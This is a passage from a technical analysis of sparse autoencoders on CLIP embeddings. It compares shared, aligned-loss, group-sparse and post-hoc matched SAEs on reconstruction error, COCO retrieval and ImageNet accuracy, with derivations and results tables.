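| Halfway direction, and a remainder for each | 0 | 2.16 | 0.8 |
| Halfway direction only | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.8 |

Under the group-sparse loss, the second row has a lower loss than separate latents at every positive λ and no reconstruction error, so a shared code needn't worsen reconstruction here. But the advantage is only 0.034λ, which raises the λ above which merging has the lower loss from 0.54 to 0.57. Separate directions also have a lower loss than the third row, which is how Dhimoïla and colleagues would describe the pair.

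Proposition 2 changes much more. The third row has the same reward as merging and no reconstruction error, so merging is never better. With cosine similarity in place of the dot product, merging is better only when the weight exceeds 2. The trade-off between alignment and reconstruction in Proposition 2 therefore comes largely from the one-latent limit.

The second latent counts towards the K latents that can be active, so sharing by merging loses less when K is fixed. Suppose an embedding contains 32 equally strong concepts, all at right angles, and K = 32. Merging every image direction with its text counterpart loses 20 per cent of the squared length. Giving every concept a second latent for its remainder leaves room for only 16 concepts and loses half.

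If, however, the remainders are the same for all concepts, every image direction is a shared direction plus one common offset. A single latent can then represent the offset for the whole embedding, so exact sharing takes up one of the 32 slots. The few high-energy features in the aligned dictionaries may represent such an offset. How much sharing worsens reconstruction therefore depends on how much the remainders vary between concepts, which can't be determined from a proof about a single concept.

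### The sweep over λ on synthetic data

Lee, Kwon and colleagues also varied the weight of each loss on their synthetic embeddings, with the distance between a concept's image and text directions fixed at 0.5. Each concept has a 1 per cent chance of being active, so an embedding contains about 15 concepts, and the shared SAE has K = 16. They measured how well each SAE reconstructs the true directions when given them as inputs, and how similar the codes of matched pairs are.

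Increasing the weight on the aligned loss made the codes more similar but worsened the recovery of directions, as Proposition 2 predicts. Increasing the weight on the group-sparse loss eventually worsened both code similarity and recovery, which fits the silent regime of Proposition 1. Training two SAEs separately and matching their latents afterwards preserved the recovery of directions and aligned the codes better than either loss did.

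The data make any other result unlikely. An SAE with 16 active latents for about 15 concepts has almost none left for the remainders, and because the remainders vary from concept to concept, no common latent could cover them. If CLIP's remainders are mostly common to all concepts, sharing would hurt reconstruction less on CLIP than it does in this sweep.

The sweep gives λ as a multiple of each original paper's default, but the default of 0.05 is about 11 times weaker on the synthetic data than on CLIP, because E[z²]/E[z] is larger. The synthetic strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives a ratio of 2, compared with about 0.18 for a CLIP code with equal weights. By Proposition 1, merging on the synthetic data should begin only at λ = 1.29, or 26 times that default.

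### The comparison on CLIP

To test on real embeddings, Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained every method on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of CC3M, with K = 32 and the same total number of parameters. They then compared the methods' codes on COCO retrieval and zero-shot ImageNet classification. The figures are averages over three runs, with recall@1 and accuracy in per cent.

| Method | COCO error | Recall@1, image to text | Recall@1, text to image | ImageNet error | ImageNet accuracy |
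|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0.118 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE with aligned loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.118 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.134 | 26.6 |
| Two SAEs, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.116 | 0.1 |
| Two SAEs, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 0.116 | 25.1 |

The group-sparse loss raises the reconstruction error by 17 per cent on COCO and 14 per cent on ImageNet. It also raises accuracy on ImageNet by 11 points but hardly improves retrieval. The aligned loss barely changes the error, and its scores on both tasks are slightly below those of the plain shared SAE, by about as much as scores vary between runs.

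Matching after training does much better than the group-sparse loss on retrieval and slightly worse on ImageNet, without increasing reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is also a poor indicator of alignment, since it is identical in the last two rows while recall rises from zero to 16 per cent.

The success of matching shows that many image latents have a usable counterpart among the text latents, and that ordinary training of a shared SAE fails to put the two together. Kaushik and colleagues claim something close to this about training, although they expect the counterparts to have a common direction. The success of matching is not evidence that the directions differ, because two SAEs trained separately number their latents differently even if the true directions are identical, and matching would work then too.

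### Where the extra error comes from

The rise in error from 0.090 to 0.105 is the main evidence from real embeddings that forcing a shared code worsens reconstruction. If the group-sparse loss had merged every image direction with a text direction at a cosine of 0.58, each embedding would lose about a fifth of its explained squared length. For embeddings of length one, that would add roughly 0.19 to the error, over ten times the increase that Lee, Kwon and colleagues measured. Either the loss merged few such pairs, or most of the pairs it merged had much higher cosines.

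Even the 0.015 need not come from merging. The group-sparse loss also shrinks every active weight, which adds error even when the directions are perfectly shared. For a latent at right angles to the others, minimising (z − a)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the weight is too small by λ/2. If both codes use the latent equally, the shortfall is λ/(2√2). With λ = 0.05, each active latent adds between 0.0003 and 0.0006 to the squared error. The table compares this estimate, again not from the papers, with the COCO errors at three values of K.

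| K | Shared SAE | With group-sparse loss | Increase | Estimate from shrinkage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.010 to 0.020 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.040 |

Shrinkage alone would produce an increase of about the measured size, and it would also grow with K. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all K latents are active and nearly perpendicular, and that λ was 0.05, although Lee, Kwon and colleagues don't specify its value for these runs. A penalty that pushes some weights to zero would add error in a similar way. At K = 64, the SAE with the group-sparse loss reconstructs no better than a plain one at K = 32.

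Someone could separate the two causes without further training by keeping the latents that the SAE activates for each input and refitting their weights by least squares, which removes the shrinkage. If the error fell back to about 0.090, the shared directions would not have added any error. If it stayed near 0.105, shrinkage couldn't be the reason, and a compromise between different directions would be a better explanation.

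### Larger models and other settings

Lee, Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more models, with larger dictionaries for the larger models. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy and then image-to-text recall@1 on COCO, both as percentages.

| Model | Shared SAE | With group-sparse loss | Two SAEs, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.7 / 6.1 | 26.6 / 7.1 | 25.1 / 16.0 |
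| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.7 / 8.9 | 34.3 / 10.1 | 29.2 / 21.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.9 / 18.2 | 45.0 / 14.2 | 35.9 / 22.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.9 / 26.5 | 53.9 / 23.7 | 42.4 / 27.4 |

The plain shared SAE does far better on the two ViT-L/14 models than on the small ones, and neither remedy clearly improves on it. Matching after training lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3 points on CLIP and by 8.5 on OpenCLIP. The group-sparse loss still raises accuracy on both, but lowers recall. It also raises reconstruction error on COCO by 15 to 22 per cent on the three added models, so it still makes reconstruction worse when the codes of a plain SAE are better aligned.

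A plain SAE on a larger model seems to put many more images and captions on shared latents, yet the distances between image and text directions followed the same overall pattern in large and small models. This is some evidence against the view that different directions are the main reason for the modality split. However, the directions could be modestly closer in larger models without changing the overall pattern, and that might be enough to explain the increase in shared latents, because an SAE with limited capacity merges the closest directions first.

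The ranking also depends on K. With K = 16, matching after training is ahead on both tasks. With K = 64, its ImageNet accuracy falls to 19.3 per cent, while the group-sparse loss reaches 33.0 per cent. The group-sparse loss has the best ImageNet accuracy in six of the seven combinations of model, K and activation function. Matching has the best recall@1 in 13 of 14 comparisons, counting each direction of retrieval separately.

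The results may differ between the tasks because COCO captions resemble the CC3M captions used for the matching, whereas ImageNet classes are often rare species. A latent for a rare bird is active for few training pairs, so its correlations are unreliable and the matching may pair it with the wrong latent. The group-sparse loss doesn't depend on a separate matching step.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

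The rival methods in this test differ slightly from the published ones. Lee, Kwon and colleagues describe each as the shared Top-K SAE with an auxiliary loss. They don't mention the random mask or separate biases that Kaushik and colleagues used, or the matching pursuit encoder that Dhimoïla and colleagues used. They also give no λ for either loss in the CLIP runs. Their code is public, so others can check these details.

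If the simplified GSAE here really had a single set of biases, its 11-point gain on ImageNet comes from the group-sparse loss alone. The original experiments couldn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the biases. The gain is also larger than the original GSAE's five points over its baseline, but the two baselines are very different, with 30.3 per cent accuracy in the original and 15.7 per cent here. The original used ViT-B/16, which is more accurate but not twice as accurate, so differences in training probably matter too.

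The missing encoder is a more serious problem for the aligned loss. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the loss's weight for matching pursuit, which can subtract a shared direction before encoding the remainder. In their results for CLIP ViT-B/32, switching from Top-K to matching pursuit changes the error more than adding the aligned loss does. The loss's failure to help a Top-K SAE is therefore weak evidence about the method as published.

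The two-SAE method has its own advantage because separately trained SAEs have separate biases and encoders. A fair comparison would give every method a bias for each modality and the same type of encoder. It would also keep the CLIP model, the training pairs, the total number of latents and the number actually active per input the same across methods. It would test each loss at a range of weights to compare alignment at equal reconstruction error.

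The most direct way to test how shared directions affect reconstruction would be to train a group-sparse SAE with one decoder per modality. Its codes would be under the same pressure to match and subject to the same shrinkage, but each latent could have different directions for images and text. Any drop in error relative to a single decoder would measure how much error the shared directions add. Any extra error that remained would have to come from the shared code itself. SPARC, which already has separate decoders, explained less variance when matched items had to use the same latents. A photograph and its caption don't contain exactly the same things, so making their codes agree can lose information even when each modality has its own directions.
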